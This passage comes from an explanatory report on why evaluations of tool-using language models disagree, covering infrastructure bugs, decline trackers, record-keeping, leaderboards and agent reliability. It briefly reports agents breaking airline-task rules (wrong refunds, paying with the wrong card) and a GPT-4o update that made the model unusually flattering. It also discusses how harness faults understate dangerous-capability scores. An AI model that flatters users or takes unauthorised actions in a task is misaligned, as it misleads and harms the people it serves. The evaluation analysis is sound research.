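The longest-lasting fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this share rose after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had consistently bad experiences while others noticed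 nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's platform, the share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

The other two faults began in late August on servers with Google's TPU chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and syntax errors into code. The other was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, and it sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

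Users complained about the decline first, and Anthropic thanked them in its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped isolate the three bugs. The company explained that its own evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms.

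The routing fault would have been hard to find with a benchmark. If misrouted tasks succeeded 10 percentage points less often, the average score would have fallen by 1.6 points at the peak, when 16% of tasks were affected, and by less than a tenth of a point in the first weeks, when 0.8% were. Detecting even the 1.6-point drop would take almost 15,000 independent trials on each date, and the peak lasted an hour. Hourly checks of log probabilities would also have had limited evidence of the fault, since even a full day at the peak rate would have included only about four misrouted replies among 24. The stray characters are easier to catch, and Anthropic now checks for them before it deploys new software.

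### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but less thorough work |
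| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful, repetitive sessions |
| New instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to 20 | Worse coding |

Anthropic's tests of the first change found slightly worse results at medium effort, which the company accepted to make replies faster. It told users about the change in the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained.

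The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too. Claude kept working with less and less record of its earlier choices, much like MiniMax's M2 in a harness that discards reasoning. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and benchmark runs rarely sit idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff.

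The third change was an instruction to the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of about this size is easy to miss in a small test suite, as the calculation at the start of this section shows.

Complaints had begun in early March, but Anthropic found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes and rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users.

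During these weeks, a tester who called the same models through the API with a fixed harness would have correctly found no change, while a company that relied on Claude Code would have correctly said that it had become worse. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand, and neither incident is evidence that it did. The tests in this section can't show whether a change was intentional, because a deliberate cut in quality and an accidental fault can look the same from outside.

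### Public trackers of decline

Complaints like these have created an audience for websites that test popular models repeatedly and announce when one gets worse. These trackers can be useful because they have a baseline from before the complaints began. But a tracker that runs too few tasks will raise many false alarms.

In a Hacker News discussion, a SWE-bench co-creator criticized a tracker that ran 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks in the earlier 50-task example, two daily scores from an unchanged model would differ by more than 11 points about once in 20 comparisons. With 300 such tasks and five runs a day, they would differ by more than about two points equally often. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault in the product's harness that lasted from January 26 to 28,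 2026, but this doesn't show that the tracker could reliably tell faults from noise.

The SWE-bench developer also warned that overloaded servers could affect the results. Another commenter replied that a tracker should measure that effect. This is fair if the tracker aims to describe what customers get, but then a drop during busy hours is not evidence that the provider replaced the model.

A more serious mistake is to compare scores from different sets of tasks. In April 2026, the makers of BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened, because its accuracy on their hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs,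 Calcraft put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, and one extra fabrication accounted for much of the difference. (BlockPort does not explain why the earlier six-task score is given as 87.6% here rather than 83.3%.) The announced drop was poor evidence of a problem with the model, although Claude Code users did have a real problem at the time.

BlockPort also mentions an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, which found that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Anthropic's account doesn't explain this drop, because the first of the three changes it describes came on March 4. The sessions came from real use, so a change in what people asked Claude to do could have contributed. The analysis may also have detected something that Anthropic did not report.

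A tracker should publish the rule it uses to raise an alarm, as AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* does. The site also gives a standard error with each score and treats models as tied when the gap between them is smaller than the error. Its alarm uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small shortfalls over time. If the test ignores the first point of each day's shortfall and raises an alarm when the total reaches ten, a lasting three-point drop adds two points a day and triggers the alarm on the fifth day. A single bad day usually doesn't trigger it. Because the alarm takes several days, the test would probably miss a fault as short as the one in January.

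Outsiders can't check a claim of decline if the tracker keeps its tasks secret. Calcraft had to know which tasks each run contained to refute BridgeBench's comparison. A tracker can keep its questions private and still publish a fixed identifier and a result for every task, so readers can count the losses and gains.

Accuracy also needs to be scored separately from cost and speed. If accuracy makes up 80% of a tracker's overall score and cost 20%, a model's score drops six points when its cost rating falls from 90 to 60, even if it answers every question as well as before. Customers may want to know about the higher cost, but it would be wrong to report that the model has become less capable.

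## Finding the cause when two scores disagree

Investigators often have no earlier baseline, only two published scores that don't match. It takes the least work to start with the two reports, then look at any saved files, and run new tests only if those don't explain the gap.

| Check | What it needs | Result that ends the search |
|---|---|---|
| Compare model names, settings and dates | Both reports | The testers used different snapshots or settings, so the scores don't show that one model changed |
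| Compare benchmark versions and formulas | Both reports, with scores for each part | One formula, applied to the same tasks, gives matching scores |
| Read failed transcripts | Transcripts and error logs | The scores match on the tasks that neither run lost to service or parsing errors |
| Rescore saved outputs | Transcripts and one grader | The scores match under the same grader |
| Repeat the run | The old setup | Identical reruns differ by as much as the two scores do |
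| Change one component at a time | Both setups | Changing one component closes the gap, and changing it back reopens it |

Scores match, for this purpose, if they differ by no more than rerun noise.

### Checks that need no new runs

Comparing the names of the model snapshots can quickly show why two scores disagree. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites GPT-4's worse programming results in 2023 as a decline "without any version change", but the results came from two different dated snapshots.

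Two testers can also follow the same instructions and end up with different tasks. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran public tests of three models and compared the results with the official records, example by example. On one benchmark, the two runs had no examples in common because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows from which the test picks its examples. Comparing task identifiers would reveal this mismatch.

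Two scores with the same name can also come from different formulas. For example, Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is 5.47 per token but 8.79 per word for the same predictions. In tool-use tests, the most likely causes of this kind are composite scores with different weights, or a comparison of pass^k with an ordinary success rate.

The next step is to read the failed transcripts. When a model seems never to call a tool, Tang and Zheng recommend checking first whether the server refused the request or returned nothing, then whether the server had a suitable parser. They recommend blaming the model only after ruling out these causes. In their own transcripts, they could identify refused requests only by searching for the harness's error message.

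Empty replies are even easier to miss. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of its harness that sent OpenAI's reasoning models requests in Anthropic's format. The API returned empty replies with no error. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem in official results. On one reasoning test, every official reply from the Pythia model was empty and scored zero, while a local copy produced answers and got a low but nonzero score.

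If errors don't explain the gap, the tester can run the same grader on both sets of saved outputs. Any gap that remains must come from the outputs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends always using the same graders and scoring criteria in a comparison, even when there are good reasons to prompt each model differently.

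Rescoring old outputs can't fix an unclear question. Ajenifujah and colleagues wrote some early tasks that required finding the item with the highest value but gave no rule for breaking ties, so the grader could reject a defensible answer. They fixed this by adding a rule to the question, which meant the old outputs couldn't be used to score the corrected tasks.

### Repeating the run and changing one component

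Suppose a model scored 68 in June and 61 in November, and the November tester used a different harness. The most informative test is to rerun the June setup now. If it still scores about 68, the November harness is the most likely cause of the drop. If it scores about 61, the harness probably isn't the cause, and either the service has changed or the June score was unusually high. Several reruns will show whether 68 is within the normal range.

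A single repeat is weak evidence of why a score changed. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest a silent infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway, so chance explains the result just as well. They acknowledge that without more information from the provider, an outsider has trouble telling new weights from a new safety policy, a serving change or ordinary randomness.

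Repeats can also show that a change to the harness did no harm. After Ajenifujah and colleagues changed only what their harness logged, 57 of 72 repeat attempts succeeded, compared with 55 of 72 on the same tasks before. A difference of two is well within chance, so the new logging probably had no effect.

The same study shows how to test a single component. Its tasks concern ultrasonic metal welding, and in one, the model must identify which of eight weld cycles shows the most tool wear. The model calls one tool to load a cycle and other tools to read its values. The reading tools always return values for the cycle loaded last. In the failed transcripts, GPT-4.1 often loaded all eight cycles before reading anything, so it received only the last cycle's values. It then often answered with the first cycle on the list.

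This pattern suggested that the cause was a setting in OpenAI's API that lets a model make several tool calls in one turn. In October 2026 the researchers turned it off, and GPT-4.1 was correct in all 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting. The July benchmark included only 18 attempts per model, so they apparently reran the default setting as well. That was the right control, because comparing only with the July results would have mixed the effect of the setting with the effects of any changes to the service since then.

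Without such a clue, the tester has to start from one setup and swap in the other's components one at a time. The size of each swap's effect can depend on the order, as the next example shows.

### Separating a new model from a new benchmark

The numbers in this example are invented. A company reports a score of 62 for its old snapshot on the old version of a benchmark. A year later it reports 71 for its new snapshot on the new version and advertises a nine-point rise. To find out how much of the rise comes from the model, a tester needs a *linking run*, which runs the same model on both versions of the benchmark. Here the tester runs both snapshots on both versions.

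| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Effect of the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| New snapshot | 68 | 71 | +3 |
| Effect of the new snapshot | +6 | +5 | |

On the old benchmark the new snapshot is six points better, and on the new benchmark it is five points better. The published rise can therefore be divided in two ways:

9 = 6 (model) + 3 (benchmark) = 4 (benchmark) + 5 (model).

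The two answers differ by one point because the model and the benchmark interact. The interaction is

(71 − 66) − (68 − 62) = −1.

This could happen if the new benchmark version repaired some faulty tasks that the new snapshot had already passed, since the repair would then help the old snapshot more. Neither answer is wrong, but "five or six points" describes the result better than an average of 5.5, because each figure is the model's gain on an actual test.

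The interaction may also be just noise. If the standard deviation between identical runs is 1.5 points, as in the software-repair tests described earlier, and the tester runs each combination once, the 95% margin is about ±4.2 points for the model's gain and ±5.9 for the interaction. Reducing the second margin to ±1 would take about 35 runs of each combination. Most testers don't need that much precision, but they do need enough runs to be sure that the model improved at all.

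If the provider has retired the old snapshot, nobody can produce the missing score of 66 with a new run. The tester can still run the new snapshot on the old benchmark, if the benchmark's tasks and tools still work, and learn that the model gained six points there. But the tester can't measure the gain on the new benchmark or the interaction, unless the new benchmark version changed only the grading. In that case, the tester can regrade the old snapshot's saved transcripts.

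A third model that is still available can give a rough estimate. If it scores 60 on the old version and 64 on the new one, the benchmark change seems to account for about four points, which leaves five for the new snapshot. This assumes that the change affected both models equally, but the repairs to Terminal-Bench affected some agents more than others. The best time for a linking run is when a new benchmark version comes out and the old snapshot still works. If the harness has changed as well, a full comparison needs eight combinations instead of four, so it is better not to change all three at once.

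### What to record for a later check

Most of these checks are impossible if the original tester kept only the score. A useful record contains the following items. (A commit is an identifier for one exact state of a program's code.)

| Item | Dispute it can settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, provider and region | Did both testers request the same model from the same service? |
| Start and end dates | Where did an alias point, and did the run overlap with a known fault? |
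| All settings, including those left at their defaults | Did one model have more reasoning or a longer output limit? |
| Serving version, with template and parser | Did the server damage the prompt or lose tool calls? |
| Harness commit | Did the prompts, tool descriptions or turn limits differ? |
| Benchmark commit and a hash of the task files | Were the tasks and answer keys the same? |
| Versions of the judge and simulated user | Did a different judge or customer change the score? |
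| Result of every repeat on every task | Is the gap larger than rerun noise? |
| Number of errors of each type | Did failed requests lower the score? |
| Full transcripts | Did the parser or grader make a mistake? |

Testers of hosted models usually can't find out the serving version. They should write that it is unknown, since a blank could also mean they forgot to record it.

Full transcripts are the most valuable item because people can use them to answer questions that nobody thought of during the test. They need to include the result of every tool call and, if the service provides it, the raw text from before parsing. At first, Ajenifujah and colleagues' harness saved each call and its arguments but not the value it returned. To trace the causes of failures reliably, they had to log the returned values too and run the 72 attempts described above. They could then replay all 15 failures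 and rule out faulty tools.

### Two papers with different records

Ajenifujah and colleagues report the test date (July 2026), the API names, the limits on turns and tokens, and every major revision of the harness. They also report that they left sampling settings at the providers' defaults and tested "whatever hosted versions the providers served" under those names. All six models ran in the same harness in the same month, so the comparisons between the models are sound even if nobody can repeat them exactly.

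The model names are the weak point. `claude-opus-4-7` refers to a fixed version, but `gpt-4.1` is an alias, so a reader has to find out separately which snapshot it pointed to in July. Recording the dated snapshot would have taken no extra effort.

In *MAVEN*, Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps a model plan and verify its tool calls. Their main table compares MAVEN, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with seven other models. They label the table "mixed-source" because they ran MAVEN themselves but took most of the other scores from *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025). A gap between two columns may therefore reflect differences in harness, date or benchmark version as well as in the model.

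Because Ghugarkar and colleagues named their source, a reader can check the copied scores, and some of them are wrong. These are the airline results for four of the models:

| Model | τ²-Bench, in the MAVEN table | τ²-Bench, in Fang and colleagues | Original τ-bench, in Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 51.2 |
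| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 44.0 |

For six of the seven models, the airline and retail rows for τ²-Bench in the MAVEN table repeat scores from the original τ-bench. Someone who found two τ²-Bench scores for o3 that differ by 12.8 points might suspect the provider or the harness and pay for new runs. Comparing the MAVEN table with the table of original τ-bench scores explains the gap without new runs.

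The mistake affects individual rows but not the overall ranking. MAVEN's 62.0 on the airline tasks ties for first place in the published table, but the correct figures put both o3 and GPT-5 ahead of it. MAVEN still leads on the average of all seven rows with 67.3, followed by Kimi K2 with 63.4. Correcting the table raises o3's average from 58.6 to 61.8.

A more serious weakness is that the table has no column for gpt-oss-120b without MAVEN, so it doesn't show how much MAVEN helped. Ghugarkar and colleagues do make that comparison on their own benchmark, where MAVEN raised the base model's score from 48% to 71%. This is much better evidence because both scores come from their own runs. For the same benchmark, they give dated names for four models but only general names for Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3, and they identify the judge only as GPT-4.1.

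### Standard records and the limits of disclosure

These papers disclose more than most. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Every result from an agent test lacked a description of the test plan and its limits. Some gaps are harmless, since a tester can't report a temperature for a model that doesn't accept one, but the tester should still record that the setting doesn't apply.

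Most disagreements go unnoticed because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold doesn't account for variation between reruns, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Batzner and colleagues propose a common file format for results. Each record lists who ran the test, how they reached the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual outputs, including tool calls. Every run has its own identifier, so conflicting results can be kept together, and maintainers publish corrections without overwriting the original record. The format has version numbers, so maintainers can add fields without rewriting old files. The records can show that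 two runs differ but, as Batzner and colleagues acknowledge, can't always show why if the serving details are missing. In their collection, the platform that served the model was unknown or missing in 98% of rows.

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose standardizing the tests as well as the records. Models would run in a common harness with fixed environments, and every score would carry the version number of the standard. Nobody would directly compare scores from different versions, a rule they take from the hardware benchmark MLPerf. The rule would prevent the misleading nine-point claim in the example above, but on its own it would leave readers unable to measure progress across a version change. Each new version should therefore come with linking runs.

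No organization has the authority to impose such a standard, as Zhu and colleagues admit. Government bodies have so far offered voluntary guidance. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026. The International Network builds on that draft and asks evaluators who refine a test to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Its guidance does not cover tool-use evaluations, although the Network notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

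One objection to full disclosure is the work involved. Reuel and colleagues argue that long forms duplicate effort and that few people have filled them in, so their system accepts partial records and displays what is missing. This is sensible for collecting old results, but new tests can meet a higher standard because the harness already has the model name, settings, errors and transcripts, and can save them automatically. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three common harnesses. Saving the outputs also looks cheap compared with repeating the runs, which they estimate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for their collection alone, not counting agent tests.

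Voluntary disclosure has also worked poorly. Where a developer and an independent tester had both reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the independent testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Leaderboards could change this by refusing scores submitted without a minimum record.

The objection about private tests is stronger, because transcripts contain the tasks, and developers could train on them. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. But most of the record can be public without exposing a task. For example, a hash of the task files lets others confirm that two runs used the same tasks without seeing them.

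Then only the transcripts need protection, and an independent examiner could read them in confidence. Alternatively, a trusted organization could run the tests itself. NIST has begun testing models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). A similar program for tool use could keep its tasks secret, but outsiders would have to trust its grading. The program could earn some of that trust by publishing complete transcripts for tasks it no longer uses.

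## Using tool-use leaderboards as evidence of progress and safety

People use leaderboards as evidence that one model is better than another, that models improved over a year, and that *agents* (models that work through long tasks by calling tools) have become dependable. Each claim needs different evidence, so a leaderboard that supports one may not support the others.

### Claims that one model beats another

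Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares models and harnesses on nine benchmarks. On the original τ-bench's airline tasks, it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56% and Claude Opus 4.1, released six months later, at 54% in the same harness. The older model passed 28 of the 50 tasks and the newer one passed 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance and is no reason to prefer either model.

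The ranking of models can also depend on how they are scored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a list of criteria, but trails it 1785 to 1800 in Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons.

Comparisons of models in the same harness used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that only two of their nine benchmarks had such results for four or more of their chosen models. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to fill the gap. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so a ranking at one effort setting may not hold at another.

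Large gaps are safer to rely on. For example, the ranking of agents on Terminal-Bench changed little after its tasks were fixed. A reader can usually trust a 20-point lead when the models ran in the same harness, as long as the claim is only about that benchmark.

### Whether models improved this year

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This large increase may not all be progress, because different organizations published the two figures, with different models and probably different setups.

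For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as 3D models, advertisements and floor plans. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good. The test is broader than a tool-use benchmark, because an agent can operate the software perfectly and still produce a poor design.

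Chance can't explain the rise, which corresponds to an increase from 6 to 99 projects out of 240, with standard errors of about 1 and 3 percentage points. Training on leaked projects could explain very little of it. The published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten that the benchmark's makers released as examples. Training on those ten could add at most 4.2 points.

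The setup is a more serious concern, because it had already changed by July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The October details below come from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the human grading.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
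| Budget per project | $30 | $150 for Fable 5, $50 for the others |
| Harness | Command line or desktop, whichever scored better | Claude Code or Codex, with control of a desktop |
| Review before submission | None described | A second agent criticizes the work and the first revises it |
| Grading | Human | Human |

Nobody published a run linking the two setups, such as an October agent tested in the July setup, so the setup's share of the rise can't be calculated exactly. GPT-5.5's score of 6.3% in the July setup gives a rough upper limit, because GPT-5.5 is probably at least as strong as the best agents of October 2025. If so, those agents would probably have scored no more than about 6% in the July setup, and the change of setup would account for at most about 4 of the 13 points gained by July. This assumes that the July setup helped the older agents no more than it helped GPT-5.5. Fable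 5's larger budget probably matters less than it seems to, because its tokens cost more and the Center for AI Safety chose both budgets so that most projects would finish within them.

The July score has changed slightly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) recorded it as 16.1%, and it is now 15.8%, which fits 38 successes out of 240 projects. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

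For November, the best evidence is a comparison within Anthropic's own table.

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

The table doesn't list the graders or the budget, and Anthropic refers readers to its system card for methods. Lenient grading could make a large difference. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project that shows why, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture made by an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch.

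If Anthropic's figures were inflated by as much as that judge's, Fable 5.2's true score would be between 14% and 18%. Fable 5.1's would be 6% to 8%, about half of what its predecessor Fable 5 got from human graders in July. That is hard to believe, so Anthropic's grading was probably close to the July standard. It is harder to rule out that the newest model had a better harness, since new prompts or retained reasoning have moved scores on other benchmarks by more than 20 points, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is 23 points.

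Even on the most pessimistic of these assumptions, the newest model scores several times as high as the best agent of October 2025, so models and the software around them, taken together, improved this year. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The newest score, 41.3%, is about sixteen times the earlier 2.5%, but that earlier score comes from six successes out of 240, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.1% to 5.4%. The ratio could therefore be as low as 8 or as high as 36. The 41.3% also can't be read as the share of all freelance work that AI can do, because the projects cover only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and exclude any work that involves talking to the client.

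Scores also rose on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows and more closely resembles the tool-use benchmarks. Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.1 at 31.4% and Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than both, at 53.9%.

### Whether agents became dependable

An agent that completes 80% of tasks may fail a different 20% every day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years to see whether newer agents are also steadier. They ran each task five times, using the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

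Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse when a request was reworded. On average, the confidence they stated became more realistic. Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. A language model judged those violations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

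The measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is called outcome consistency. For a task that the agent passes in a share p of its runs, it is

(2p − 1)².

A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. With five runs per task, the average also shows how often two runs of the same task disagree:

share of disagreeing pairs = 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency).

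Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes results for each agent, and their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Two runs of the same task therefore gave different results between 8% and 28% of the time.

Part of the plateau in overall reliability arises because the researchers designed the score to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has 0.85. Resistance to disturbances makes up a third of the overall score and was already above 0.9 for most agents, which leaves little room for improvement. For a company that wants a task to succeed every time, pass^k is more useful because it rises with both accuracy and consistency.

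The agents' poor ability to recognize their own failures is more troubling. The tracker reports the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its users can't save much work by checking only the answers it is unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person, because then nobody reviews its work before it takes effect.

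The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models are from mid-2026, before GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, which limits its support for claims about all agents. After the first version, the researchers corrected the consistency formula, which had given zero to any task without a unanimous result. They also closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers and fixed a fault that had made every spreadsheet task fail. The earlier and later figures therefore don't form one series.

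There is less evidence for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. This is only one workplace with a demanding standard, but the result suggests that agents with high benchmark scores are not yet dependable there.

The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has stopped adding new models while it concentrates on measuring reliability, which another accuracy score would not have captured. Agents were also approaching the maximum score on some of the team's accuracy tests. The team declared CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific papers, solved after Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual grading. Kapoor and colleagues had also found behavior in the transcripts that accuracy scores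 did not reveal, such as agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card. Because of the pause, the top airline score of 56% is not evidence of what 2026 models can do.

### Why the direction of an error matters for safety

For a measure of progress, a score five points too low is about as bad as one five points too high. An error on the low side is worse in a *dangerous-capability test*, which measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. A score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is, and most faults in a serving stack or harness lower scores.

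Suppose a developer adds extra protections to any model that passes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model can pass 25%, but timeouts make three in ten runs fail at random, so it scores 17.5% and the developer releases it without the protections. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same fault would have lowered the model's rank by a few places.

Broken tool calls can also make an agent look well behaved. In the airline tasks, an agent violates the rules by issuing a wrong refund or changing a booking without permission. If the parser drops its calls, the agent can't do either. Testers should therefore count violations only among runs where the agent's calls worked, and report how many such runs there were.

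Safeguards can also make results misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with more permissive safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic assessed risk on Mythos, which is the right choice for finding out what the model can do, because the Fable result would understate the danger if the safeguards failed. However, the Mythos result would overstate the danger of the service offered to the public.

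Scores on these tests may not be comparable between companies. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but notes that the two labs' scores come from different tasks.

Some setups instead make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, which can lead to needless restrictions and less trust in the next warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) shows how stated test conditions help readers judge whether a result overstates the danger. Both models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute also disclosed some conditions that made the result more alarming and others that made it less so.

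| Condition | What it does to the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Measures the model's ability, but overstates what ordinary users could do |
| No active defenders | Overstates the danger to a network that people are watching |
| Extra starting access, from a setup error | Makes the task easier by an unknown amount |
| Hardened network with no planted way in | Makes success more impressive |
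| Rate given for completed runs | Depends on why any other runs stopped |

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network. If it had the same extra access, the setup error can't explain the difference between the models, and the result is strong evidence that ability rose. It is weaker evidence about defended companies, because the institute did not test one. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. A reader given only the success rate could not have judged the evidence on ability and on defended companies separately.

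### Which system a safety claim describes

Suppose an auditor tests a hosted model and concludes that it is safe enough for some use. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that people who call the model later often can't tell whether this conclusion applies to them. Their argument has three premises:

1. A safety claim concerns the configuration that someone tested, including its filters, system prompt and routing.
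2. A public model name does not fix that configuration.
3. Later users of a hosted model usually have only the name, the model's output and whatever the provider tells them.

So they can't tell from the name whether the claim still applies. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim *unbound*. It may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can reliably find that system again.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since removing a filter can turn a refusal into an answer even if the weights stay the same. On the second premise, the fingerprint data show that many configurations served each dated OpenAI name, but they don't show that those configurations differed in ways that affect safety. Kapoor and colleagues add that some providers replaced the weights behind an endpoint without notice. Ristea and Mavroudis also cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT unusually flattering.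 OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model's name never changed. This episode is good evidence about undated names but weaker evidence about dated API snapshots.

The third premise depends most on the provider. A provider that announces every important change and keeps old versions available gives later users much more information than a model name does. Users still have to trust the provider, and even an honest one may not know about a change, as Anthropic's routing fault showed.

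In practice, the problem matters most for audits. An auditor often tests a model before release, and the public then needs to know whether the released system is the same one. If nobody can tell, the regulator has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat the released system as untested. A safety result from the developer's own service also may not hold when another company hosts the model.

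One reply is that users only need a configuration that behaves the same way, not the identical one. If a provider moves a model to new chips and the model still refuses the same requests, the old safety claim should still hold. Ristea and Mavroudis partly accept this, because they count a name as unstable only if its configurations differ materially. The reply works well for common behavior, because a tester can check whether a model still refuses about 90% of some kind of request with a few hundred prompts.

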